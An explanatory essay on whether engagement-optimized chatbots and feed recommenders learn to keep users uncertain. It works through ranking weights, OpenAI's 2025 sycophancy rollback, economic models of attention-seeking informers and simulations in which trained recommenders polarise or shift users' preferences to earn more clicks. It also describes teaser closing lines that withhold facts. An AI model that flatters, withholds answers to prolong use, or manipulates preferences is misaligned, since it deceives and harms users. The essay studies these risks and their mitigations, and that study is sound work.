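# Whether AI systems optimized for engagement learn to keep users uncertain and arguing

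## What it would mean for a system to keep a question open

Engagement is how much people use a product, measured by clicks, replies, time spent, conversation length and return visits. Companies have long tuned social media feeds to raise engagement, and companies that run chatbots such as ChatGPT collect many of the same measurements. Someone who has an answer has one less reason to stay, so critics worry that a system tuned to keep people might learn to leave their questions open, by withholding what they need or by showing them arguments.

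Suppose a woman pastes a job offer that expires on Friday into a chatbot and asks whether to accept it. The job pays more than her current one and comes with a signing bonus, but a clause on the last page requires her to repay the bonus if she leaves within a year. The chatbot might explain the gain in pay, point out the repayment clause and list the things only she can weigh, after which she closes the app and decides. Or it might praise the offer, say that letters like hers often contain a catch and offer to explain, so that she keeps writing back. The company's log would show one message, a short visit and perhaps a thumbs-up in the first case, and four messages over eleven minutes in the second, but it wouldn't show whether she decided well in either case.

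That evening she opens a feed. She reads a post advising people to look for repayment clauses before they sign, then scrolls on. In another post, someone says that anyone who takes a first offer is a fool, and two hundred people are arguing underneath. She adds a reply and returns twice to see who has answered. The feed logs a click, a reply, several minutes and two more visits, but she has learned nothing about her contract.

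### From clicks and ratings to behaviour

A recommender is a system that chooses and orders the items a user sees. The company stores what past users did with past posts, and engineers fit a model to those records so that, for any user and any post, it outputs the probability of each possible action. When the woman opens her feed, the recommender gathers candidate posts, computes those probabilities, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results:

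score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(click) + …

In its simplest version, engagement-based ranking puts the post with the highest score at the top. X, formerly Twitter, has published code for this kind of ranking. In a walkthrough of the code, codepointer, in *[x-algorithm] How X Decides What 550 Million Users See*, counts eighteen predicted probabilities and one continuous measure for each post. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* puts the number at about sixty, probably from a different release, and the list includes negative reactions such as muting, blocking and reporting.

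The ranking depends heavily on the weights. When Twitter released part of its ranking code in 2023, most of the important numbers were missing, but CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, drew attention to a readme file that gave a few. Taken at face value, the file made a like worth half a retweet and a reply worth 27 retweets, so one reply counted as much as 54 likes. The two posts about job offers show the effect, using invented probabilities. If the sober one has a 10% chance of a like and a 0.1% chance of a reply, it scores 0.10 + 54 × 0.001, or about 0.15. If the quarrelsome one has a 2% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, it scores 0.02 + 54 × 0.01, or 0.56, which is much higher even though it is a fifth as likely to be liked. These weights are out of date, and replies can be friendly or hostile, but this formula counts a thank-you the same as an insult.

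Chatbots acquire their behaviour differently, through a process that OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes. Developers begin with a base model that has learned from a large body of text. They fine-tune it on examples of good responses written by people or other models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less so.

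People cannot score every draft by hand, so developers commonly train a second model, called a reward model, to predict a signal of approval or use. They then use its scores to train the chatbot or to select among its outputs. A reward model trained on thumbs-up clicks learns to predict those clicks. If it is instead trained on whether the user sent another message, the chatbot's training will favour whatever tends to draw another message. Each of these signals is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the developer really wants, which here would be for the woman to understand her offer.

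In April 2025 OpenAI had a public failure with a proxy. An update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The new version was markedly more sycophantic, agreeing with and flattering users at the expense of accuracy or good advice. In an A/B test, a randomised comparison of two versions of a live product, users had seemed to like the update. Some of the company's expert testers had thought the behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update anyway and withdrew it within days. In its first post about the failure, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

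The episode makes it plausible that signals from users can change a chatbot's manner in ways its developer did not intend. It is weaker evidence that those signals can teach a chatbot to keep a question open. OpenAI had combined several changes in one update and offered only an early assessment of their separate effects. A thumbs-up also measures approval, which a user can give while ending the conversation.

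### Open, settled and wrongly settled

The worry covers three outcomes, withholding, prolonged dispute and dependence, which harm different people and need different remedies. Withholding means leaving out something the system could have said at once, so that the user has to continue, as when the chatbot hints at a catch in the letter. The feed only orders other people's posts, so it has no answer of its own to withhold. The harm there, if there is one, is that a dispute between those people continues after it has stopped being useful. Dependence here means continued or growing reliance that the user's own purposes do not explain, and it can develop even when every answer is prompt, correct and complete. Our job-seeker gets good advice about the offer, then asks about her notice letter, then about each email to her new manager, until she no longer writes one alone. If she just has a new question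 each week, her return visits are not evidence of dependence.

All of this falls short of resolution. A question is resolved when the user has a correct and sufficient answer, or correctly knows that none is available, and can stop pursuing it. If nobody can know whether the user's new employer will survive the year, for example, learning that resolves the question as far as anything can.

The end of a conversation is weak evidence that the user got a good answer. If the chatbot had told her to take the job because she deserved it, she might have signed that night, content, without reading the clause. This is false resolution, where the user stops, or becomes certain, on a wrong or one-sided answer. Conversation length is therefore a poor measure in both directions. A short exchange may do serious harm, and OpenAI listed "urging impulsive actions" among the faults of its April update. Rewarding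 short conversations to prevent withholding would encourage false resolution.

OpenAI (2025) ranks possible answers from best to worst in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. An honest "I don't know" therefore ranks above an answer that falsely settles the question, and a chatbot that admits real uncertainty is withholding nothing.

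The same goes for a clarifying question when the system needs the reply. In one of the document's examples, a user sends a blurry photograph of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for. The right response is to ask for the name on the label. Another user asks about popular colleges in Rochester, without saying which Rochester. OpenAI wants the model to answer for the one in New York State and mention that there are others, because a trivial question wastes the user's time. The answer also ends by offering more information about any of the colleges. This offer is harmless because the user can ignore it and lose nothing she asked for. A teaser is a closing line that hints at unstated information in order to draw another message, as some of ChatGPT's closing lines have done. Offers and teasers can look alike. One way to tell them apart is to ask the system for whatever it hinted at and check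 whether the reply contains a fact that it could and should have included in the original answer.

Some cases resist the definition. The Model Spec includes a maths tutor whose developer has told it to give hints and never the full solution. The student demands the solution, and OpenAI wants the tutor to keep to hints. This is withholding by the letter, and most teachers would approve. Harder is the user who asks for a resignation letter, to hand in tomorrow. OpenAI's preferred reply puts off the letter and reminds the user of an earlier wish to save for a home; simply supplying the letter counts as a violation. Someone counting turns in a log could not distinguish this from stalling. (OpenAI has since revised the document, most recently on 18 August 2026 according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), so these examples show its thinking as of 2025.)

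A job offer is a similarly awkward case. OpenAI announced in August 2025 that on big personal decisions, such as whether to leave a boyfriend, ChatGPT should ask questions and weigh pros and cons rather than give a verdict. That seems defensible, because the verdict depends on what the person values, which the chatbot does not know. But it does not justify withholding the repayment clause. For such decisions, the charge of withholding should therefore rest on facts and considerations the system could have supplied, not on the missing verdict.

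### Where the behaviour could come from

Suppose a chatbot ends most of its answers with a hook. This might come from training on an engagement signal, a feature of the interface, or a line in the system prompt, the instructions that a developer places before the user's messages and can change without retraining. Users also have their own habits. An anxious person will ask a chatbot the same question five ways, and then ask her sister, however the chatbot was trained. People also argued about careers before platforms ranked their posts.

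OpenAI changed the first two separately when it repaired the April update. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt, which quickly softened the behaviour. On Monday it began restoring the older model, which took about a day. An outsider chatting with ChatGPT that weekend would have seen its manner change but couldn't have told which part of the system had been changed.

Training includes more than training on engagement. If the people who wrote the example responses tended to end with a friendly question, the model will have learned to do the same by imitation, even if no measure of use was involved. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI concedes that training can inadvertently teach behaviour that contradicts the company's own rules. Some cases are mixed. A developer might compare ten system prompts in an A/B test and keep the one with the best retention, the share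 of users who come back after a stated number of days. The developer would then have used engagement to select the prompt, though the model itself learned nothing.

To say that a system *learned* to keep questions open is to claim that optimizing for engagement caused the behaviour, which would not have grown otherwise. A clean test would train two copies of one model, one on the engagement signal and the other on something else, such as correctness. Both need the same amount of training because almost any further training shifts a model's style. They should also run under the same system prompt and face the same mix of users. If withholding rises only in the copy trained on engagement, rises further as the signal gets more weight, and stays low when the experimenter repeats the training without it, that is strong evidence that engagement training caused it. For a feed, the equivalent test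 is to assign users at random to engagement-based ranking or another order, such as newest first. Researchers can learn from a released chatbot's logs that hooks are common, but they cannot tell from the logs alone where the hooks came from.

### Two expectations

Kevin Systrom, who co-founded Instagram, told the StartupGrind event in 2025 that AI companies were trying to "juice engagement". He complained that whenever he asked a chatbot something, "at the end it asks another little question". According to NDTV's *Instagram Co-Founder Slams AI Companies For 'Juicing Engagement' Through Chatbots* (2025), he thought the companies did this on purpose to inflate figures such as time spent and daily active users. OpenAI replied that its model often lacks the information for a good answer and may ask for clarification. That does not fully address his complaint, since a model that needed more information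 would be expected to ask before answering, not after. Systrom knows how consumer apps chase such figures, but he was inferring the companies' motive from outside. The questions he described are equally consistent with a trained habit, a line in a prompt or plain imitation.

The complaint rests on the expectation that satisfied users leave, so optimizing for engagement favours delaying the answer. Anthropic, which makes the rival chatbot Claude, made a milder version of this point when it argued against advertisements in Claude. It wrote that advertising would give it a reason to optimize for time spent and return visits, and that the most useful exchange may be a short one that resolves the request and prompts no further conversation.

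The opposite expectation is that satisfied users return, so engagement favours good answers. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) gives the fullest statement of this view. It says that the company does not aim to hold people's attention, that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked, and that the company cares whether users leave having done what they came for. OpenAI also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, because it believes people come back to a useful product and eventually subscribe. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said in an interview covered by 404 Media that OpenAI could do many things to increase time spent in ChatGPT but doesn't, because its long-term incentive is to stay aligned with its users.

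Altman concedes more to Systrom than he may seem to. If those steps would get users to spend more time, then the company has a real incentive to take them, at least in the short run, and is holding back by choice. Return visits are also a form of engagement, and they rise both when people are well served and when people become dependent.

The two expectations are easier to reconcile if we specify which signal a company optimizes and over what period. Fortune quoted Vox writer Kelsey Piper's guess about the April update, which was that flattering answers probably win a side-by-side comparison but users hate flattery when it is everywhere. Delay could work the same way. Suppose a full answer takes one message, a drawn-out answer takes four, and after each question the user returns with another with probability *p*. The expected number of messages is the number per question divided by (1 − *p*),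 so full answers with *p* = 0.9 produce ten messages. Drawn-out answers produce more than ten as long as *p* stays above 0.6, so a company that counts messages gains from delay unless it irritates people badly. A company that counts only return visits loses from delay if *p* falls at all, unless the missing piece is itself what brings the user back. These numbers are invented. How far *p* falls matters most, and that depends on whether the woman with the job offer can tell that the chatbot knew about the clause all along. Economists have studied this trade-off in models of an informed party who gains from a listener's attention.

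## Economic models of an informer who gains from attention

*Engagement Maximization* (Hébert and Zhong, 2022) models a platform that earns in proportion to the attention a user gives it. The user has one decision to make and would rather make it soon. She is rational, knows how the platform works, updates her beliefs correctly on everything she sees, and can leave whenever she likes, but she can take in information only so fast. The platform chooses what information reaches her and when. It never lies, and it has no stake in what she decides. Hébert and Zhong proved that the platform's best strategy leaves her no better off than if she had decided without any information.

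### One decision, worked through

The model's simplest case has two actions and two states of the world, which fits the job offer well enough. Suppose the woman thinks the offer is equally likely to be good or bad for her. The right choice is worth 1 to her and the wrong one −1, so deciding without more information is worth 0 on average. Each unit of time she waits lowers her payoff by 2.

The platform can send a signal that points to accepting or declining and is right with probability p, its precision. The signal arrives at random, α times per unit of time on average, so the expected wait is 1/α. Until then she sees only material that has no bearing on the offer. Silence teaches her nothing, because the signal is equally likely to arrive whether the offer is good or bad. Her capacity ties frequency to precision:

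α × [ln 2 − H(p)] ≤ 1, where H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

H is Shannon's entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, and ln 2 is its value for a 50:50 belief. The bracket is therefore the amount of uncertainty that the signal removes. A more precise signal removes more, so it has to come less often. If the platform uses her full capacity, the expected wait is equal to the bracket, and the whole arrangement is worth this much to her:

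V(p) = (2p − 1) − 2 × [ln 2 − H(p)]

The first term is her average payoff from following the signal, and the second is her loss from waiting for it. If she could design the signal herself, she would raise p until the loss from waiting for a little more precision equaled the gain in her average payoff. That happens when the odds of the signal being right, p/(1 − p), equal e, so p = e/(1 + e), or about 0.73.

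Hébert and Zhong then consider a rarer signal with p = 4e/(1 + 4e), or about 0.92. It is worth much less to her, but still something, so she waits for it. The platform can make the signal slightly rarer still, until V(p) = 0.

| Signal | Precision | Expected wait | Payoff from deciding | Cost of waiting | Value to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one she would choose | 0.731 | 0.11 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
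| Rarer and more precise | 0.916 | 0.40 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| The platform's best | 0.924 | 0.42 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |

From the top row to the bottom row, the user's wait nearly quadruples and her gain falls to zero. The platform chooses the signal she would have chosen if each unit of waiting time had reduced her payoff by 0.80 instead of 2.

The user doesn't give up halfway because, until the signal arrives, she has the same 50:50 belief and the same expected wait ahead of her as when she started. She can't recover the time she has already spent, so if the visit was worth starting, it is still worth continuing, however long it has lasted.

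The general result follows from two limits. The improvement in the user's decision must cover her expected cost of waiting, or she would never begin, and she cannot learn more than her capacity multiplied by the time she stays. Hébert and Zhong show that the platform can always reach both limits through what they call dilution. It picks the beliefs it wants her to end up with, then mixes the signals that produce them, rarely and at random, into content that doesn't change what she believes.

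They also point out that profiting from attention instead of money is wasteful. A platform that could charge money would sell her the 0.73 signal, because she would pay the most for it, and charge up to 0.24. She would still have no net gain, but she would get her answer in about a quarter of the time. This somewhat supports Anthropic's argument against advertisements, though a subscription business that optimizes its product for time spent would have the same problem.

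### Suspensive and decisive signals

Hébert and Zhong call a signal *decisive* if it is strong enough to make the user stop and act at once. After a *suspensive* signal, she still wants to continue and is at least as uncertain as when she arrived. At 50:50 she cannot become more uncertain, so the platform can only keep her there until a decisive signal arrives.

Suppose instead that she starts out thinking there is a 40% chance that the offer is good. The platform then has more room to shift her belief. It can move her to 50% or 60% and back again before it sends something decisive. It can't let her drop to 35%, because the remaining information would no longer be worth the wait and she would leave. With these payoffs, anyone who arrives more than about 73% sure that the offer is good, or that it is bad, leaves immediately, whatever information the platform provides.

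In *Engagement Maximization*, a revised version of the paper forthcoming in *Theoretical Economics*, Hébert and Zhong (2026) ask which of these plans the platform would stick to if nothing bound it to its promises. Suppose it moves her from 40% to 50%. Further information is now worth more to her than it was at the start, so the platform would be tempted to stretch the wait again to get more of her attention. A rational user foresees this, so the only credible plans keep her exactly as uncertain as she was at the start, which here means at 40% or 60%. The platform still gets as much attention as it would with binding promises.

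One credible plan moves her back and forth between those two beliefs. She reads a good case for accepting, then an equally good case for declining, and is no nearer an answer. This is the closest these models come to the quarrel about job offers in her feed. In this theory, a platform can profit from keeping a dispute alive, but it has no particular reason to prefer doing so, because it earns just as much by showing her only irrelevant material until the decisive signal.

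### The user leaves late, and surer than she wanted to be

The theory predicts that users make up their minds late and end up more certain than they would have chosen to be, not that they stay in doubt. Every optimal plan ends with a decisive signal, and the woman leaves 92% sure when she would have stopped at 73%. Hébert and Zhong prove more generally that, under fairly mild conditions, the user's final beliefs lie outside the range of those she would have chosen to reach.

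The model also doesn't predict false resolution. Hébert and Zhong call the final beliefs "extreme" and loosely connect them with complaints about "rabbit holes" on video platforms. But the signals in the model are honest, so a more extreme belief is also a more accurate one. The woman would choose wrongly 27% of the time with her own signal and about 8% of the time with the platform's. People who worry about rabbit holes usually have misleading material in mind, which the model doesn't include. In the paper's other application, a teacher who wants to hold the attention of students who care only about a test gets them to learn more of the tested material than they would have chosen to, which most people would call good teaching.

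Even the extra certainty depends on which kind of attention earns the company money. The 2026 version adds a platform that earns only when users attend to material irrelevant to their decision, such as sponsored posts. Under the entropy measure used above, this platform gives the user exactly the useful information she would have chosen, then adds padding until she is indifferent between staying and leaving. In the job example, precision falls back to 0.73, so her beliefs are no more extreme than she wanted. But about half her time is wasted, because she gets about 0.12 units of padding on top of the 0.11 units she needed.

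In an extension to the 2022 paper, Hébert and Zhong remove the capacity limit and let the platform maximise time spent. The user could now learn the truth at once, and ideally she would, but the platform instead reveals the whole truth at a random moment. With the job example's payoffs, she waits half a unit of time on average, entirely because the platform withholds the information. A chatbot with a repayment clause to report is closer to this version than to the original, since the clause takes a few seconds to read.

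### Fixed waits, random waits and adverts

*Attention Capture* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2022) also uses a model without a capacity limit. It shows that if any stream of information can produce a given pattern of staying and leaving, a designer can produce the same pattern with a single type of stream, in which the user grows steadily more uncertain while she waits and learns the whole truth when she stops. Other types of stream can produce the same departures, so the result doesn't imply that users of real platforms must become more confused as they scroll.

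The platform's best way to delay information depends on how it values extra attention. If each additional minute is worth less to it than the one before, the best plan is to reveal everything at a fixed time and nothing earlier. If each is worth more, the best plan is to offer a constant chance of the full answer in every period. Koh and Sanguanmoo compare the general solution to adverts that viewers cannot skip. The user learns nothing while an advert runs, and when it ends she gets either the answer or another advert. She finds it just worthwhile to watch the next one because she cannot recover the time she has already given, even though she might have been better off never starting.

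If a platform promises a fixed wait, it has an incentive to announce another ten minutes when only one is left. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that it can remove this incentive by revealing some of the information during the wait. The platform can't take that information back, so each disclosure improves the decision the user could make by leaving now and reduces how much longer she would be willing to wait. By the last minute, the platform has nothing to gain from extending the wait.

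Economists also study users who enjoy suspense for its own sake, like a sports fan who stops watching once one team is far ahead. Such a user partly wants a long, evenly matched argument, so the delay is not just a drawback for her. Measuring how strongly withheld information holds real people's attention requires experiments.

### Patience and prior leanings

Saeedi, Shen and Shourideh (2024), in *Getting the Agent to Wait*, assume instead that both the platform and the user discount the future, so that a benefit is worth less the later it comes. In their introductory example, an informed decision is worth twice as much to the user as an uninformed one. Suppose her benefits lose value at 5% a minute. If the platform promises the answer at a fixed time, she will wait at most (ln 2)/0.05 minutes, or about 14. If it instead offers a constant chance of the answer each minute, it can hold her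 for 20 minutes on average. She accepts the longer average wait because, with discounting, she gains more from an answer that comes early than she loses from one that comes equally late. A platform more patient than its users therefore prefers the random plan, while a less patient one prefers the fixed time.

What the user already believes also affects the order in which she learns things. Suppose she and the platform both think there is a 70% chance that the offer is good, and the platform is more patient than she is. At first the platform reveals only good news, so she may get confirmation at any moment if the offer is good but hears nothing if it is bad. Silence is therefore mild evidence against the offer, and her belief gradually falls from 70% towards 50%, where an answer is worth most to her and she is easiest to keep engaged. After that, the platform reveals either answer at a steady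 rate.

The result changes when the woman and the platform disagree. If she is more optimistic about the offer than the platform is, she values a promise to tell her as soon as it proves good. The platform expects to lose little by making that promise, because it doubts it will have to keep it. Saeedi and colleagues call this "catering to the bias". An impatient platform always does this, though sometimes only after a period of silence, and a patient one does it when the disagreement is large enough. In some cases the platform confirms only what she already leans towards, throughout the exchange. She may then find out early if she is right, but she finds out late if she is wrong. Every confirmation in the model is true, although the behavior looks like sycophancy from the outside.

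Saeedi and colleagues suggest that this fits a 2021 field experiment by Levy, in which Facebook's algorithm was less likely to show people posts from outlets they disagreed with, even when they had subscribed to them. It does, but the result also fits a recommender that only predicts clicks and has no plan about the order of news, so the experiment can't be used to distinguish the two.

### Personal and common news

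All of this assumes that the platform can tailor the news to each user. Saeedi and colleagues compare this with the case where the platform cannot tell who believes what and must send everyone the same news, as a newspaper does. To keep the attention of people with different opinions, the platform must then release information faster. It may also let one group leave with only part of the truth in order to keep the other. Tailored news comes more slowly but is more accurate.

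In a numerical example from Saeedi and colleagues, some users put the chance that a claim is true at about 65% and others at about 20%. Users also drop out at random. If the claim is true, about 70% of the believers and 30% of the doubters learn this when the news is tailored to them. When everyone gets the same news, only about a quarter of the doubters learn it, and about 60% of the doubters still put the chance below 20% when they leave. Saeedi and colleagues conclude that personalisation need not make polarisation worse. That is a fair reading, but it rests on one set of numbers. Both kinds of news also come from a platform trying to maximise engagement, and the example does not compare either with a source that just reports the news.

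Interruptions also affect whether doubt lasts. In the models above, the user always stays until the decisive signal arrives, so she loses only time by waiting. Once users drop out at random, 70% of the doubters leave even the tailored stream without learning that they were wrong. The platform does not aim to leave them mistaken, but its delay gives them more time to drop out before the signal arrives. An outside deadline, such as a job offer that expires on Friday, would have the same effect as a random interruption.

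### When the user keeps some of the gain

Hébert and Zhong assume that the platform knows its user's preferences perfectly and can send her any stream of information it likes. They describe this as what platforms aim for with unlimited data and computing power. A small error about her preferences would lose the platform all its earnings from her. If it sets the wait for a user who values her time at 2 per unit, but she values it at 2.2, the arrangement is worth about −0.08 to her and she leaves at once. A cautious company would therefore offer users more than the minimum needed to keep them, with a larger margin the less it knew about them. Whether training would lead a real system to such a strategy is a separate question.

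Limits on the signals can matter even more. The platform gains by moving the user's belief from 50% to 92% in a single jump, past the point where she would have stopped. If each item she reads shifts her belief only by a tiny amount, she will leave as soon as she reaches 73%, and the platform cannot move her further. Hébert and Zhong prove that with two possible states, the platform can then do no better than give her the information she would have chosen herself. In the job example, she waits 0.11 and keeps the full 0.24. If no single item could move her belief by more than ten percentage points, she would never leave more than about 83% sure. With three or more states, some conflict remains because the platform can still feed her information on side issues.

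This suggests that the problem is more likely to arise with questions a single fact can settle. One fact can settle whether the offer contains a repayment clause, and an informer can withhold it. She is more likely to rely on many small impressions to judge whether she would enjoy the work, and an informer has less to gain by releasing those slowly.

All of these models also follow a single question to its end and leave out users who return later with a different one, so they do not test OpenAI's claim that satisfied users return. Still, Hébert and Zhong's omission of a rival platform matters, because a user who gains nothing from a platform has no reason to prefer it to staying away and would leave for any slightly better alternative.

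*Dynamic Competition for Attention* (Knoepfle, 2024) models informers who compete for a user's attention. In each round, every informer offers some information, and the user either spends a little attention to consult one of them or stops and decides. An informer earns one unit each time she consults it. An informer without rivals cannot do better than to reveal everything with a small fixed probability each round and otherwise nothing. If the full answer is worth 1 to the user and she values the attention she spends each round at 0.02, that probability is 2%. On average, she stays for 50 rounds and spends attention worth exactly as much to her as the answer.

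With several informers, the result depends on how one informer's information affects the value of another's. Knoepfle's result requires that each informer's knowledge be worth more to the user the less the others have told her, as when several people have seen roughly the same thing. There is then an equilibrium in which she learns everything in the shortest possible time, and each informer receives attention only for what it adds to what all the others tell her. Suppose she is estimating a quantity, her loss is the squared error, and the available information would cut her expected loss from 1 to 0.2. Under Knoepfle's formula, a single informer who held all of it would receive attention equal in value to the whole 0.8 reduction. If two informers held half each, each would add only 0.13 to what the other had told her, so she would give up 0.27 in attention and keep a net gain of 0.53. As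 the number of independently informed sources grows without limit, she learns the truth immediately and the attention she must give falls to zero.

Knoepfle shows that this equilibrium exists and is the best one for the user, but does not show that competitors must reach it. It can also fail when pieces of information are useful only together. If one source has the contract clause and another has the law needed to interpret it, neither source is much use alone, and Knoepfle gives an example in which such dependencies block communication entirely.

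Other work on competition gives mixed results, partly because it concerns informers with different aims. *Competing to Persuade a Rationally Inattentive Agent* (2019) is about rivals who each want the user to choose them. If attention takes enough effort, the user learns from only one of them, and they provide as much information as she would have chosen for herself. In *Timely Persuasion with Opposing Senders* (2026), two parties with opposed interests try to influence a receiver by timing truthful reports. Competition helps the receiver when the party that moves first does best by using its full reporting budget, but when budgets are low the receiver ends up no better off than by default. *Attention Manipulation and Information Overload* (Persson, 2013) shows that competing suppliers can even leave people knowing less, by overloading their limited attention. Persson's result seems closer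 to the feed, where two hundred people are already competing to advise the woman about job offers.

Chatbots look more like Knoepfle's case. If she asks two chatbots that can both read her letter, they have nearly the same information about it, so neither could withhold the repayment clause for long. This protection weakens if one has two years of her messages and the other has only the letter. The more information an informer has about her that no rival has, the more attention it can require from her before it answers.

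## When a learning system would find the strategy

The platforms in these economic models know what a user's time is worth to her and use that to work out the best plan. A system in training starts with no plan and shifts towards whatever scores well, so it can only find a strategy whose benefits show up in the scores. Whether they do depends largely on how much of what happens after the current response counts towards the score.

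### How far ahead the score looks

Suppose a system acts at each step *t*, by writing a reply or choosing a post, and the user's reaction earns it a reward *r*ₜ. Training on the next response maximises the expected value of *r*ₜ alone. Training on a whole session, or on later visits too, maximises a sum:

*r*ₜ + γ*r*ₜ₊₁ + γ²*r*ₜ₊₂ + …

Here γ, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much later rewards count. An action can also change the user's state, meaning what she believes, what interests her or how much she trusts the product. Those changes affect only later rewards, so if γ is zero, training does not favour an action for producing them. If γ is high enough, training can favour an action that earns less now but leaves the user in a state that earns more later.

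*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories. The system loses 100 points the first time it shows him one, but doing so turns him into someone who likes them, and it gains 100 points for each one after that. A system scored on a single recommendation would not show him any. If the score is the total over three or more recommendations, the best policy is always to convert him, and the converted Bob wants the system to keep showing them.

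Much of today's training uses short time horizons. The simplest engagement-based ranking adds up the predicted reactions to one post. *Position* (2026) describes a similar limit in chatbot training, which relies on single-session labels of which response is better and rarely measures longer-run outcomes. But some systems train on longer horizons. *RecoMind* (2025) trained a recommender on the cumulative reward of a session and deployed it on a video streaming platform, where engagement rose. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) describes how to train chatbots on a reward that stays at zero until some outcome occurs. A company could make that outcome a solved problem or, just as easily, a return visit.

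### A teaser over one visit and over many

Unlike converting Bob, a teaser increases engagement immediately. In an invented example, the woman with the job offer sends another message after a complete answer with probability *q* = 0.3 and returns after each visit with probability *r* = 0.6. On average, she sends 1/(1 − *q*) messages per visit and makes 1/(1 − *r*) visits. Teasers raise *q* to 0.6, but their effect on *r* is unknown.

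| Closing style | Chance of return | Messages per visit | Visits | Total messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete answer | 0.6 | 1.43 | 2.50 | 3.57 |
| Teaser, no effect on returns | 0.6 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 6.25 |
| Teaser, some users put off | 0.5 | 2.50 | 2.00 | 5.00 |
| Teaser, break-even | 0.3 | 2.50 | 1.43 | 3.57 |
| Teaser, many users put off | 0.2 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 3.13 |

A system scored on whether the next message arrives, or on messages per visit, will favor the teaser. If messages are counted across all visits, the teaser scores higher only while the chance that the user returns stays above 0.3.

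So a longer horizon can discourage teasers, even though it encourages the system to convert Bob. This complicates the proposal to make systems safe by keeping them short-sighted. *MONA* (2025) describes a training method that scores each step on its immediate result and on an overseer's judgement of where it will lead. The method removes the incentive to set up future rewards but leaves an incentive to sway the overseer, who is the user when a chatbot learns from its users' ratings. Carroll and colleagues likewise found that shortening the horizon helps only partly and can create other incentives to influence people.

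*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), a summary of what experimenters at 15 online platforms have learned, describes an experiment close to this example, in which Microsoft deliberately made the results of its search engine, Bing, less relevant. Users put more effort into refining their queries to finish the same task, then gradually lost confidence and came back less often, which is the pattern in the lower rows of the table. However, Bing's users could see that the results were poor, whereas someone reading a teaser may not realise that the chatbot could have told her everything at once.

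Even a company that looks at later behaviour can miss the loss. Simionato, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects* that a change may look good in the short run and neutral in the long run, yet reduce total value because users leave. In the example, an analyst who compared messages per visit a year later would still find 2.5 against 1.43, and the data would no longer include the people the teasers drove away.

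### Simulated users who can be changed

Several research groups have tested whether ordinary learning algorithms find strategies whose rewards come only later. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) simulated a recommender that offers one user 30 articles in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and is rewarded for clicks. Their "strong left" user begins by clicking on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. Each right-wing article makes him more likely to click on left-wing ones, up to 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans trained the recommender with Q-learning, which estimates the total future reward of each action in each situation.

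With left-wing users, the trained recommender spent roughly the first quarter of the session identifying their political leaning. In the second quarter it mostly showed them right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on. It then switched to left-wing articles, which they now clicked on more than before. It did the reverse with right-wing users. From the start, it showed the centrist, whom it couldn't polarise, what he liked. The same phases appeared with four kinds of user that weren't included in its training.

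This strategy can increase total clicks despite an initial loss. Each right-wing article shown to the strong-left user loses the recommender 0.3 expected clicks. If eight of them moved him to the ceiling (the eight is invented), the recommender would lose 2.4 clicks, but it would then gain 5.25 from fifteen left-wing articles because he would click on 75% of them instead of 40%. A recommender scored on the next click would never show him the right-wing articles.

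However, a crude alternative that chose sources at random for the first third of the session, then stuck with whichever had done best, earned similar rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that training repeatedly led to polarising users when a milder policy earned about as much. The similar rewards could equally mean that polarising users added little, so a small penalty might have been enough to stop it.

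Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, compared a recommender that learned from immediate engagement with one that learned from long-run engagement. Their simulated users gradually adopt preferences that suit what they expect to be shown. Some preferences make users' choices more predictable, which lets a recommender get more engagement from them. The long-run recommender got more engagement, 7.49 against 5.71. But when the researchers scored the chosen items by users' initial preferences, the long-run recommender got −0.08 and the short-run one 1.99, so the long-run recommender's users ended up choosing items that would have been worth about nothing to them at the start.

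The short-sighted recommender had no incentive to push users in the same direction but still did so, less strongly. This shows that removing the incentive does not eliminate the effect.

A third version paid a penalty when users moved away from their starting preferences, or from those they would have developed under random recommendations. It scored 6.21 when judged by users' starting preferences and 5.28 on engagement. The loss of engagement is about 30%, though the researchers call it slight, and it leaves this version below even the short-sighted one. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a related safeguard that limits how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences relative to a baseline. Both approaches require estimating what the person would otherwise have come to like, which nobody can observe.

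A long-run recommender also learned the manipulative strategy from logged interactions, without experimenting on the simulated users themselves. The team fitted a model of users to the logs, then trained the recommender entirely against that model. When they ran it on the original simulated users, it reached an engagement of 6.40 and scored −1.24 by the users' starting preferences.

### Who built the users?

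These simulations cannot show that real people are as easily influenced as the simulated users. Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote the polarisation rule themselves, though they based it on research into social media, and Carroll and his co-authors say they chose a setting in which manipulation would be rewarded. The results do show that a standard algorithm will exploit a way of changing users if one exists and the score includes the resulting gain.

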